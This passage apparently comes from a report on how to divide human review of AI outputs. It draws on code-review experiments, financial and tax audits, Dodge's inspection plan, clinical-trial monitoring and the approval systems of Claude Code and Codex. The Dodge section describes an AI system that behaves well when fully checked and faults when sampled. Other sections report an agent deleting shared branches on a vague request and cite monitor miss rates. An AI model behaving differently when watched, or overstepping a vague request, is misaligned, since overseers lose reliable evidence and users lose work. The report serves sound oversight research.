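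Online chess provides some evidence on how people divide time between decisions, because thinking longer about one move improves it but leaves less time for the rest. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2021) used millions of moves to compare the gain from a little more thought with the loss from having less time later. For skilled players, the gain and loss were close enough that the data could not rule out that they were equal. The search rule requires the same balance of a reviewer with several outputs. Weak players adjusted too little when they were short of time. Reviewers have fewer chances than chess players to learn this skill, since they may never find out what they missed, while chess players see a clock and soon know whether they won.

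### Checking code that looks right

A reviewer of AI outputs usually has to devise the test as well as choose where to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and in the remaining two, it failed those checks and a comment exposed the problem. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

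Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Code that passed the checks at the first attempt was as likely to be defective as correct, though participants did not know this. Someone who knew both rates and found nothing wrong should still have put the chance of a defect at 38%. Yet in 34 of the 43 reviews that missed a defect (79%), participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they repaired one.

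Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The Poisson model implies the opposite for reviewers who all plan to search for the same time, since those who find a defect can stop early. The times differed from this pattern partly because they included repairing the defect, and perhaps also because some people gave up searching much sooner than others. The figures therefore do not show that five more minutes would have caught the missed defects.

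The catch rate also depended heavily on the task. In one task, the code for adding up members' bills ignored refunds, and 9 of 12 people caught the mistake. In another, the code wrongly merged back-to-back class times, such as a class ending at ten and another starting at ten, and 1 of 12 caught it. Confidence hardly varied between tasks. The overall rate of 39% is an average over six defects that the researchers chose, and another six could have given a very different figure.

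Programming skill seemed to help people catch silent defects. Beginners caught 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Why activity is not the same as searching for faults

Reviewers had checked something in most of the cases where they missed a defect. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review of a silent defect got.

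| Stage of the review | Number that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| some check beyond the automatic ones | 65 |
| a check of a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| recognition of the defect | 30 |
| repair of the defect | 26 |

By far the biggest drop is between reviews with any extra check and reviews with a specific one. In 23 reviews, people made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work. Of the 40 reviews with a specific check, 65% ended in a repair. In two more cases, people repaired the defect by reading and editing the code without a specific check.

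A test checks for a particular fault only if that fault would change the chance of passing. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of the fault by the chance that code with the fault passes, divided by the chance that code without it passes.

In the billing task, correct code and code that ignored refunds both had a probability of 1 of giving the right answer on the supplied example, so rerunning it any number of times leaves the odds of this fault unchanged. Testing a canceled charge would not have helped either, although it sounds relevant. But if a member pays 50 and gets a refund of 50, correct code gives a total of 0 and the faulty code gives 50, so a reviewer can detect the fault by running that test once.

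Running the example could still expose other faults, such as a crash. But reviewers go wrong when they treat passing a test for one kind of fault as evidence about all kinds. One participant described running the tests and the automatic check: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another noticed that the supplied example did not cover the requirement to ignore capital letters, tested that requirement and found the defect.

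Asking the same agent to check its code has a similar weakness, because the agent may misunderstand the requirement the same way twice. Tests that an agent writes can be useful, but the reviewer has to know which requirements they cover.

Five of the 35 reviews that exposed a defect failed because the participant did not realize what the result meant. A reviewer can guard against this by writing down the expected answer before running a test. Someone who has written "total: 0" is less likely to overlook a total of 50. This precaution follows from the figures, but the experiment did not test it.

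The search models measure attention in minutes, so applying them requires knowing how much of a review is spent on tests that could reveal a fault. Records of activity are a poor guide to this. Participants who caught a defect did not type faster or move the cursor more than those who missed it. They spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones either.

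People's own ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. But they gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough. Comparing ratings between people was not useful, because some people simply gave higher ratings than others.

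### Do earlier failures make reviewers more careful?

Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for how hard each task was. They suggest that a failure makes people more alert and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

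But fading alertness can hardly be the whole explanation. People caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round of tasks. If a failure raised their alertness and the effect then wore off, the catch rate should have fallen back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Only six people saw the sequence with a correct task in between, so chance or differences in their ability may explain much of the result. Overall, people caught silent defects about equally often before and after a visible failure.

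Showing people their own mistakes is a more promising way to make them careful. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They caught 28% of the silent defects in that round and 51% in the next. The share of reviews that included some extra check stayed at about 92%, but the share in which participants recognized the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Their checks also seemed to become more specific, but that change could be due to chance.

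Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant also began to suspect a trap in the tasks, which would be less likely in ordinary work. People remained overconfident despite the feedback and were about as confident as before when they missed a defect. In most jobs, reviewers learn of a missed fault only if it causes trouble later, but a company that plants faults in the queue can tell reviewers the same day which ones they missed.

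### Signals that tell people where to look

Better interfaces have mainly helped people recognize which cases need more suspicion or thought. Under the search rule, reviewers should treat risky and routine outputs differently, but people do this too little on their own. In the experiments in *Warnings and Endorsements*, people could adjust an AI's predictions. They should have adjusted more in unusual cases, where the AI had few similar examples to learn from, but they adjusted by similar amounts in all cases. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only usual or only unusual cases.

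In a second experiment, a warning on unusual cases reduced this distance by 35% on average, an endorsement of usual ones by 28%, and both together by 49%. If the reduction applied equally to the first experiment, people who saw a mixture of cases would still be 24% to 41% further off than those who saw only one kind. For a reviewer who is short of time, an endorsement may be as useful as a warning, because it shows which outputs to skip. The experiment measured the accuracy of predictions, though, not how people divided their time.

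An interface can also show how uncertain the AI is about each answer. In two online experiments, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues found that people made better decisions with this information than with the AI's predictions alone (*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, 2023). In the second experiment, several ways of presenting the uncertainty helped.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people judging whether statements were true made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Under the search rule, this is sensible if confident predictions are rarely wrong, since the time is worth more elsewhere. If they are often wrong, showing them directs people's attention away from the errors they are there to catch. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were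 overconfident about their own information.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment that compared two kinds of AI help with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked those moments as important. In a third set of games, the players had no help.

Showing players the best move improved their immediate move the most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Attention signals, which marked the moment, led players to think harder. These signals improved the immediate move by less, but also improved later moves. Expert players gained more than 70% as much from the signals as from seeing the best move, while weaker players gained less.

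In code review, an attention signal would mark the function that calculates refunds without saying whether it is right. The chess results suggest that such marks would help experienced programmers most, and that a verdict may be better when the reviewer has no time to think. But the chess program was almost always right about which moments were critical, while a tool that marks risky code will often be wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) warns that bad AI predictions tend to make even experts perform worse.

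General warnings are easier to provide because the tool does not have to identify the risky cases. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which telling people about AI errors and biases could make them less likely to adopt those biases. But a warning that makes a reviewer equally suspicious of all 400 actions in a day's queue does not help them decide which ones to check.

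None of these signals identifies which test the reviewer should run. Even if a tool marked the refund code as risky, a reviewer who only reran the supplied example would still miss the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues propose interfaces that show what a passed check establishes and highlight the requirements that no test covers, but they have not tested these interfaces. A company could test the idea by giving half its reviewers a list of untested requirements with each output, then comparing how many planted faults the two groups catch and how long they take.

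## How do auditors and inspectors divide their attention?

Accountants, tax agencies, factories and sponsors of clinical trials had to ration checking long before AI existed. Much of their practice is similar to what models of optimal attention recommend. They concentrate on items where a fault would matter most, check some items at random, and check more after finding a fault. Field studies of government inspections suggest that good targeting can prevent two or three times as much harm as random selection. But inspectors rarely know how many faults they miss, and much of the benefit of inspecting people and companies comes from deterrence, which may not work on an AI system.

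### Financial audits

An auditor judges whether a company's accounts contain errors large enough to mislead investors. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US public companies, requires auditors to set a materiality level, the size of error that would matter to a reasonable investor. They must then set a lower limit for each account, called the tolerable misstatement, because small errors can add up. If materiality is $100,000, undetected errors of $30,000 in each of four accounts would exceed it, since they total $120,000. A company that can accept only a limited amount of total harm from its AI agents would similarly need a lower limit for each kind of output.

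The PCAOB's auditing standard *AS 2110* requires auditors to assess where errors are likely before they choose any tests, and to consider what has changed since the last audit. *AS 2301* requires more persuasive evidence where the risk is higher, and ranks ways of testing a company's internal controls. Asking the staff gives the weakest evidence and is never enough alone, while redoing the work gives the strongest. A reviewer who accepts an agent's statement that it tested its code is relying on the weakest kind of evidence.

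Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, auditors should examine every item for which they cannot accept the risk of sampling, such as one whose error alone could exceed the tolerable misstatement. They can sample the rest and project the errors they find. In the standard's example, an auditor who checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000 projects a total of $60,000. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, the auditor could not accept the account without further work.

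Auditors can also favor large items when choosing a sample. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) describes monetary unit sampling, in which the auditor samples individual units of money and checks the invoices that contain them. If the auditor takes every 20,000th dollar in the accounts from a random starting point, the sample always includes an invoice for $20,000 and has a 10% chance of including one for $2,000.

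For AI outputs, the equivalent is to make the chance of checking an output proportional to the harm a fault in it would do. Output B in the earlier example would then be ten times as likely to be checked as output A. The search rule would divide time equally between them at first, because a fault is ten times as likely in A. Sampling by harm alone ignores that difference in likelihood, a problem auditors reduce by taking larger samples where they judge the risk to be higher.

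### When has an auditor checked enough?

*AS 2315* gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate a 5% rate of departures from a company's control procedures. If a sample of 60 items contains no departures, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. If it contains two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. The first result matches the 3/*n* bound, which also gives 5% for 60 clean checks.

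Auditors need smaller samples when they have other evidence. An appendix to the standard expresses this as

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD.

AR is the risk that a serious error exists and the whole audit misses it. IR is the risk that such an error arises, CR the risk that the company's own controls miss it, AP the risk that the auditor's other tests miss it, and TD the risk that the detailed check misses it. Suppose the auditor accepts an AR of 5% and cautiously sets IR at 100%. If the company's controls miss half of such errors and the auditor's other tests miss 30% of those, the detailed check can miss up to 33% of the errors that remain.

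For a check that must rule out a 5% fault rate, this would reduce the number of clean items required from 59 to 22. A company could use the same reasoning for AI outputs that have already passed automatic tests, if it knows how many faults those tests miss. The formula multiplies the risks as if they were independent. If the automatic tests and the human reviewer overlook the same kinds of fault, the true risk is higher than the formula gives.

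The formula's result differs from the probability that an output has a fault after a check finds none, which Bayes' rule gives. In the earlier example of a 10% fault probability and a check that misses 37% of faults, the formula gives 3.7% and Bayes' rule gives 3.9%. If the fault probability were 50%, the formula would give 18.5% and Bayes' rule 27%. The PCAOB describes the formula as a planning aid that leaves some factors out.

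In the search models, a reviewer stops when the expected benefit of another minute no longer outweighs the value of the time. *AS 2315* justifies sampling in much the same way, by weighing the time needed to examine everything against the consequences of a wrong conclusion. But *AS 2301* requires at least some direct testing of every significant account, however good a company's controls seem. This offers some protection when the risk assessment is wrong.

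*AS 2301* also requires auditors to make some of their testing unpredictable. They can arrive unannounced, vary the timing of their tests, or check items too small to attract attention otherwise. Testing during the year may expose problems early, but the auditor then has to do more work at the end of the year to cover the remaining months. If the company has changed a control since the auditor tested it, the auditor needs new evidence.

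### What a sample cannot reveal

An auditor cannot find missing items by sampling the recorded ones. *AS 2315* suggests looking for unrecorded debts by starting from later payments and checking whether the accounts include the purchases behind them. Someone who wants to know whether an agent logged all its actions should likewise start from the files that changed and check whether the log includes the actions that changed them. A reviewer can find requirements that the agent ignored by going through the list of requirements and looking for each one in the code.

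Auditors also have to investigate the cause of each error. IAASA notes that if several errors share a feature, such as the same product line or month, the auditor may decide to test every item with that feature. Auditors can treat an error as a fluke only in extremely rare cases, after extra work has given them a high degree of certainty that it does not represent the other items.

Even a perfect sample is of little use if the auditor doesn't recognize the errors in it. The PCAOB's formula assumes that good supervision makes this risk negligible. The PCAOB also inspects completed audits, which it chooses partly by risk and partly at random. The auditing firms cannot influence the choice.

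According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the share of Ernst & Young's inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 37% in the 2023 inspections to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The article puts the probability that chance explains the drop at 1 in 6,000. The firm's audits may have improved, or the inspectors may have found a smaller share of the deficiencies that existed. Similarly, a company whose reviewers report fewer AI faults can't tell from that count alone whether the AI improved or the reviewers missed more. Planting known faults would help it check whether its reviewers had become less likely to notice them.

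### Tax audits

The US tax authority, the IRS, combines risk scores with random audits. *IRS Return Selection Process*, a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, describes an automated score called DIF that ranks tax returns by how likely an audit is to find errors. GAO found that the IRS used this score to select the returns for 59% of 1.1 million face-to-face audits of returns received from 1992 to 1994.

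Checks also vary in length. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*, the IRS closed about 626,000 audits of individuals in fiscal year 2022, 85% of them by mail. A mail audit usually covers one or a few items on a return. The IRS's National Research Program thoroughly examines a small, partly random sample of returns to learn what kinds of errors people make and how common they are.

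The IRS has sometimes gone a long time without such audits. GAO's *Tax Administration* reports that when the agency began auditing about 47,000 randomly selected returns for 2001, its last detailed study dated from the late 1980s. Random audits recover less money than targeted ones. They also affect more taxpayers who reported correctly, since Henderson and colleagues found that methods that recovered more money tended to audit fewer returns that needed no change. Random audits are therefore worthwhile mainly for what the agency learns from them.

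Random audits also made it possible to measure deterrence, the effect of an audit on what taxpayers pay in later years. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, by Boning, Hendren and colleagues, used them to estimate that this effect raises at least three times as much revenue as the audit itself. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025), two members of the team, report that a dollar spent on audits initially raises $2.17 on average. Including deterrence, an additional dollar raises more than $12 from people in the top tenth of incomes and $5 from those in the lower half.

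If deterrence raises three times as much revenue as a tax audit itself, only a quarter of the total comes from errors that the auditor finds. A reviewer who corrects an AI output may get only the equivalent of that quarter, unless the correction also improves the model or its instructions.

Boning and colleagues also studied the 40% reduction in audits between tax years 2010 and 2014. They found that the lost audits would have raised about as much revenue as the others and required less spending per audit. Under the search rule, the lost audits should have raised less than average, because an agency should give up its least productive audits first. The scores may have ranked returns poorly, or staffing and other limits may have influenced the cuts more than the scores did. Either way, an organization should not assume that cutting review by 40% will remove only the least useful checks.

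Another problem is how an agency measures success. GAO found that the IRS judged a selection program called DDB mainly by the share of audits that led to no change in the tax owed. This measure counts a $50 error the same as a $50,000 one. An AI team that judged its review by the share of checks that found a fault would similarly favor output C, which is the most likely to have a fault but has the least expected harm. In a pilot of a new scoring model, the IRS measured the revenue from audits, which is closer to the search rule.

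GAO also found that some of the program's risk scores varied by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The public may reject even an accurate score if it leads an agency to audit some groups more than others. Agencies must also be able to explain their choices. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* describes a pilot that uses AI to help select returns for research audits. GAO warned that incomplete documentation could make it hard for the IRS to retain knowledge of the models and apply them consistently.

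### Dodge's plan for factory inspection

In 1943, H. F. Dodge published a plan for inspecting goods as they come off a production line. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) summarizes its rule. The inspector checks every item until *i* items in a row have no defect, then checks a fraction *f* of later items. After finding a defect, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

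Suppose a reviewer applies this plan to AI outputs with *i* = 50 and *f* = 10%. If 1% of the outputs are faulty, it takes about 65 checks on average to get 50 clean ones in a row. The reviewer then checks one output in ten, and about 1,000 outputs go by before the next fault turns up in a check. In each cycle, the reviewer therefore checks about 165 of 1,065 outputs, or 15.5%. For any fault rate *p*, the long-run share of outputs checked is

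f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

The table assumes that the reviewer finds and corrects every fault in the outputs they check.

| True fault rate | Share of outputs checked | Share of outputs still faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 15.5% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 23.4% | 1.53% |
| 4% | 46.1% | 2.16% |
| 10% | 95.6% | 0.44% |

When faults are common, long runs without a fault are rare, so the reviewer checks nearly everything. The share of outputs that are still faulty after review peaks at 2.2%, when the initial fault rate is about 4%. The reviewer can therefore guarantee a limit on this share without knowing the fault rate or having a risk score.

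Dodge's plan is useful because the inspector does not know the fault rate, so finding a fault suggests that the rate may be high. If the rate were known and constant, and faults were independent, finding one would be no reason to be more suspicious of the next output. The plan ignores differences in harm, so it suits a stream of similar outputs better than a mixture of routine and dangerous ones. The workload can also jump tenfold at any moment, which a reviewer with a fixed hour for checking cannot handle unless the agent slows down.

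The guarantee depends on what quality engineers call statistical control, which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman) defines as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but the limit is different.

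The limit is much higher in the extreme case where an agent makes no errors while the reviewer checks everything, but gets every output wrong while the reviewer checks a random tenth. On average, nine faulty outputs get through before the reviewer catches one and returns to full checking, and the next 50 outputs are all good. Nine out of 60 outputs are then uncorrected faults, or 15% instead of 2.2%. An AI system that could detect when every output was being checked could come close to this pattern. An update that made a model worse just after a clean run would also let more faults through than the table shows.

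The plan is also sensitive to missed faults. If the reviewer catches only 63% of the faults in the outputs they check, and the true fault rate is 10%, then 5.3% of the outputs would still be faulty, instead of 0.44%. The reviewer overlooks some faults, which also makes some runs look clean when they aren't, so the reviewer returns to light checking too early.

### Clinical trials

The sponsor of a clinical trial sends monitors to the hospitals that take part. Traditionally, monitors spent much of their time on source data verification, comparing entries in the trial's database with the original patient records. In risk-based monitoring, the number and type of visits depend on the trial's risks. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* distinguishes plans that rely mainly on one assessment before the trial from those that reassess each hospital during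 the trial.

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) compares the two approaches in a randomized study called ADAMON. The lighter, risk-adapted monitoring was not inferior, meaning that any disadvantage was within a margin the researchers considered acceptable. They also note that extensive monitoring, with its focus on verifying data, had often overlooked systematic problems in how hospitals ran their trials.

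Comparing two records can reveal a copying error, but not an error that both records share. If a nurse measures blood pressure with a faulty device, the patient record and the database will contain the same wrong number. Because the two match, the monitor can verify any number of these entries without discovering the fault, like the programmers who reran the supplied example.

A small sample can reveal problems that affect many records at one hospital. Suppose 20 hospitals have 100 records each, and one hospital has misunderstood an instruction in 30% of its records. A monitor who can recognize this error and checks ten records at each hospital has a 97% chance of finding it, using 200 checks instead of 2,000. The same sample would catch only about a tenth of isolated copying errors, so sampling is a good choice if those errors do little damage or if software can check for them.

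Other studies of risk-based monitoring are less conclusive. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* describes an emerging consensus that verifying all the data is an inefficient way to find discrepancies, but finds little evidence about how well the alternatives work or how much money they save. Monitors in the study feared they were missing systematic errors between their infrequent visits. The study recommends adding central checks, which a sponsor can make without visiting the hospital.

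Sponsors have been slow to change, even though regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan have adopted the approach. *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* attributes this to the expense of new technology, a belief that the method suits only large and complex trials, and fear of errors in unverified data. AI companies may face the same fear when they ask reviewers to stop reading every output.

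### Do targeted inspections prevent more harm?

To know whether targeting works, researchers must estimate what would have happened without an inspection. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, could do this because the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, had randomly chosen some workplaces to inspect from a program for dangerous ones. An inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries on average over the next five years, or 9%.

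The researchers then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries other ways of choosing workplaces would have prevented. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Inspecting those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

These two criteria can conflict. Suppose an inspection would prevent 4% of the 50 injuries expected at one workplace and 20% of the 20 expected at another. The inspector should visit the second, where the inspection would prevent four injuries instead of two. The search rule makes the same distinction by including how quickly a reviewer would find a fault. But Johnson and colleagues' result suggests that simply ranking by expected harm can capture most of the gain. This is encouraging for AI review, where the risk of a fault is easier to estimate than the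 effect of a check. However, their estimates come from past data, not from an agency's use of the new rankings.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the rate of inspections at a group of industrial plants, assigning the extra inspections randomly. The plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more often than before.

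The regulator concentrated its ordinary inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. Similarly, the AI agents' confidence scores in Chatrath and colleagues' study were weak but still did better than random selection.

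Random inspections may also have achieved little because the regulator rarely acted on what they found. An earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), found that the regulator mostly reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters. Inspecting a moderately dirty plant then makes little difference. Similarly, checking an AI output is useless if the reviewer would make the same decision whatever the check revealed. An AI company that wants random audits to reduce harm as well as measure it has to decide beforehand what it will do about ordinary faults.

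*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies how the US Environmental Protection Agency treats repeat offenders. Plants that keep violating air pollution rules face high fines and may become "high priority violators". The paper uses data to estimate a model in which plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment. In the model, pollution damage would rise by 164% without escalation if total fines stayed the same. Fines would have to rise by 519% to keep the damage the same.

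A simplified example shows why escalation can be effective. Suppose a plant has just violated a pollution rule and will do so again next year unless it spends 5 on repairs. If every violation leads to a fine of 3, the plant will pay the next fine rather than make the repairs. If the first violation instead leads to a warning and the second to a fine of 6, the plant will make the repairs, because it can still avoid the fine and the repairs cost less. It then pays no fines and pollutes less.

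A fault also justifies more scrutiny of an AI agent because it suggests that the agent's fault rate is high. Suppose a company thinks an agent is equally likely to have a fault rate of 1% or 10%, which gives an expected rate of 5.5%. If a randomly chosen output turns out to be faulty, the higher rate becomes ten times as likely as the lower one, and the expected rate rises to 9.2%. The agent's next outputs therefore deserve more review time, even if the agent cannot respond to a threat.

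### Practice compared with the models

The table sets these practices beside the models' advice.

| Models' advice | Agreement in practice | Disagreement in practice | Plausible reasons for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search rule: check where another minute prevents the most harm | Auditors examine every item that could be a serious error alone; the Indian regulator concentrates on the dirtiest plants | An IRS program mainly counted audits that changed the tax owed, whatever the amount; some trial sponsors still verify all data | Unknown detection rates; fairness; fear of blame for unchecked items |
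| Random audits: give every item some chance of a check | The IRS makes research audits; the PCAOB selects some audits at random | The IRS went more than ten years between detailed studies | Lost revenue; burden on honest taxpayers |
| Stopping: stop when more checking costs more than it is worth | Auditors take smaller samples when they have other evidence; Dodge's inspector checks less after a clean run | Auditors must test every significant account directly, however low the risk seems | Legal defensibility; protection against wrong risk estimates |
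| Timing: check after changes, and unpredictably if behavior responds to checks | Auditors retest controls that have changed and make some unannounced checks | Dodge's plan requires no extra checks after a change in production | The plan assumes a stable process |

Regulators sometimes inspect more than the faults they find would justify, because inspections also deter violations. Legal defensibility probably matters most for auditors and trial sponsors, who may have to explain a missed error to a court or regulator years later. They can more easily defend having checked every account than an estimate that another hour of checking was not worth the money. AI companies may face similar pressure as they are sued over harmful outputs, and might then prefer fixed minimum checks to the most efficient ones.

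Fairness applies differently in AI review, because the people affected by an output may have a claim to equal treatment, while the output itself does not. If an AI system helps decide loan applications and reviewers check only the large loans, applicants for small loans have less protection from its mistakes.

### Where AI outputs differ

An audit sample does not need to grow with the number of items, since 60 clean checks support nearly the same conclusion about 1,000 invoices as about 17 million pull requests. But the number of undetected faults does grow, because a fault rate of 5% means 50 faulty invoices or 850,000 faulty pull requests. Auditors can tolerate many small errors because they judge the accounts as a whole. A low average fault rate is less reassuring with AI agents, because one bad action could destroy a database.

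AI systems also work much faster than the companies that auditors examine. Dodge's plan assumes that the inspector can return to full checking as soon as a defect appears. Suppose an agent produces 600 outputs an hour, 5% of them faulty, and reviewers check a tenth of the outputs but are an hour behind. By the time they find a fault, another 600 outputs have gone out, including about 27 with uncorrected faults. To get the benefit of the plan, the company would have to hold outputs back until reviewers catch up.

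Frequent model updates make old evidence less useful. An auditor can give some weight to last year's tests, and the IRS kept using some risk scores for decades. But a new model can change the behavior of every agent in a company at once. A company using Dodge's plan could return to full checking after each update, which would take at least 50 checks. That is easy if a team's agents produce 1,000 outputs between updates, but a team with only 60 outputs would have to check nearly all of them.

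Finally, copies of a model are more likely to share faults than separate taxpayers or factories are. An inspector who finds a broken filter at one company learns little about the filters at another, but one agent's misunderstanding may affect everyone who uses the same model for the same task. Fifty clean outputs in a row are also weaker evidence of reliability if they all come from one easy kind of task. The auditors' practice of tracing every item with a common feature is therefore even more valuable for AI outputs, where that feature might be a model version, a tool or a line in the instructions. If companies shared what they found, a check by one could also protect the rest.

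## How is human review of AI actions allocated today?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, software now decides which of a coding agent's actions to show a person, and it shows very few. Fixed rules let most actions run without review, and an AI model judges the rest. A person sees an action mainly when the model has blocked several in a row or when the agent asks for help. Like the search rule, this keeps human attention away from routine actions. But the companies publish too little for anyone to tell whether the software selects the right actions for human review.

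### How an action reaches a person

A fixed rule can require approval for an action, an automatic risk check can block it, a monitoring model can flag it, the agent can ask a person about it, or someone can find it in the logs afterwards.

Fixed rules largely determine which AI actions people review. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands, but cannot reach the internet. It must request approval for anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what happens to 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. A second AI model reviews the other 720 and approves 713. After the seven refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue in four cases and stops to ask the user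 in three. The user therefore has to consider 3 actions instead of 720, though the numbers vary with the task and settings.

Which actions get reviewed matters as much as how well they are reviewed. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, advises users who get too many routine requests to widen the sandbox a little, for example by permitting one exact test command. A rule that permits every command beginning with "python" would let the agent do almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of Claude Code's command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and that many of these rules are nearly as broad.

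### One action, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident at the company in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code, some kept only on the user's computer and others shared with colleagues on a server. The agent listed the shared branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

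In auto mode, an AI model replaces the user as the approver. Claude Code first checks whether the action uses a tool that cannot change anything, such as file search, or whether the user has already allowed the action. It then checks whether the action only edits a file inside the project, which the user could undo from the version history. The deletion meets none of these conditions, so the model reviews it.

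The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first answer is to block, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and the user may have meant only branches on their own computer.

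The user still isn't notified when an action is refused. The agent is told why and can try something safer, such as listing the old branches and asking which ones to delete. Claude Code stops and consults the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

Sending refusals back to the agent spares people many false alarms. In Anthropic's tests, the model blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. At these rates, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about five in six refusals would be mistakes. With only 52 dangerous cases tested, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

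The quick answer alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, as in Turan's study, the second look helps only when fewer than about 1.5% of actions are dangerous. A false alarm may matter less here, since the agent can try again. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the limit falls to about 0.08%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. Users can tell what they agreed to better than any model can, so asking them about dangerous actions that the model classifies as authorized might be a good use of human attention.

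### What the published rates count

Several published percentages look similar but count different things. Some come from an Anthropic study of how much freedom users give AI agents. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints the study, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* and Blockchain News report figures from it.

| Rate | What it counts | Source |
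|---|---|---|
| 97% | permission requests that Claude Code users approved | Anthropic |
| 39% | plans by Claude Code that users rejected | Anthropic |
| 99.1% | requests that users at OpenAI had approved and the reviewing model approved too | Trębacz and colleagues |
| about 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions | sessions in which Claude Code users let every action run without asking | Resilient Cyber |
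| about 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | turns in which users interrupted Claude Code | Blockchain News |
| about 10% | sessions at the company Gusto in which the model refused at least one action | Anthropic |

People who approve 97% of requests are not necessarily careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who cared only about safety would approve 99.9%. The 99.1% rate measures how often the model agrees with people who approve nearly everything, so it is evidence that the model rarely gets in the way, but not that it is safe. To test safety, Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases, and the model refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent went dangerously beyond its task.

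Experienced users approve more actions in advance but also interrupt more often. They may be moving from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. The Greek Courier notes that advance approval may also have grown because Claude Code asked about every action by default and some users changed the settings once they knew the product.

### When a monitor raises an alarm

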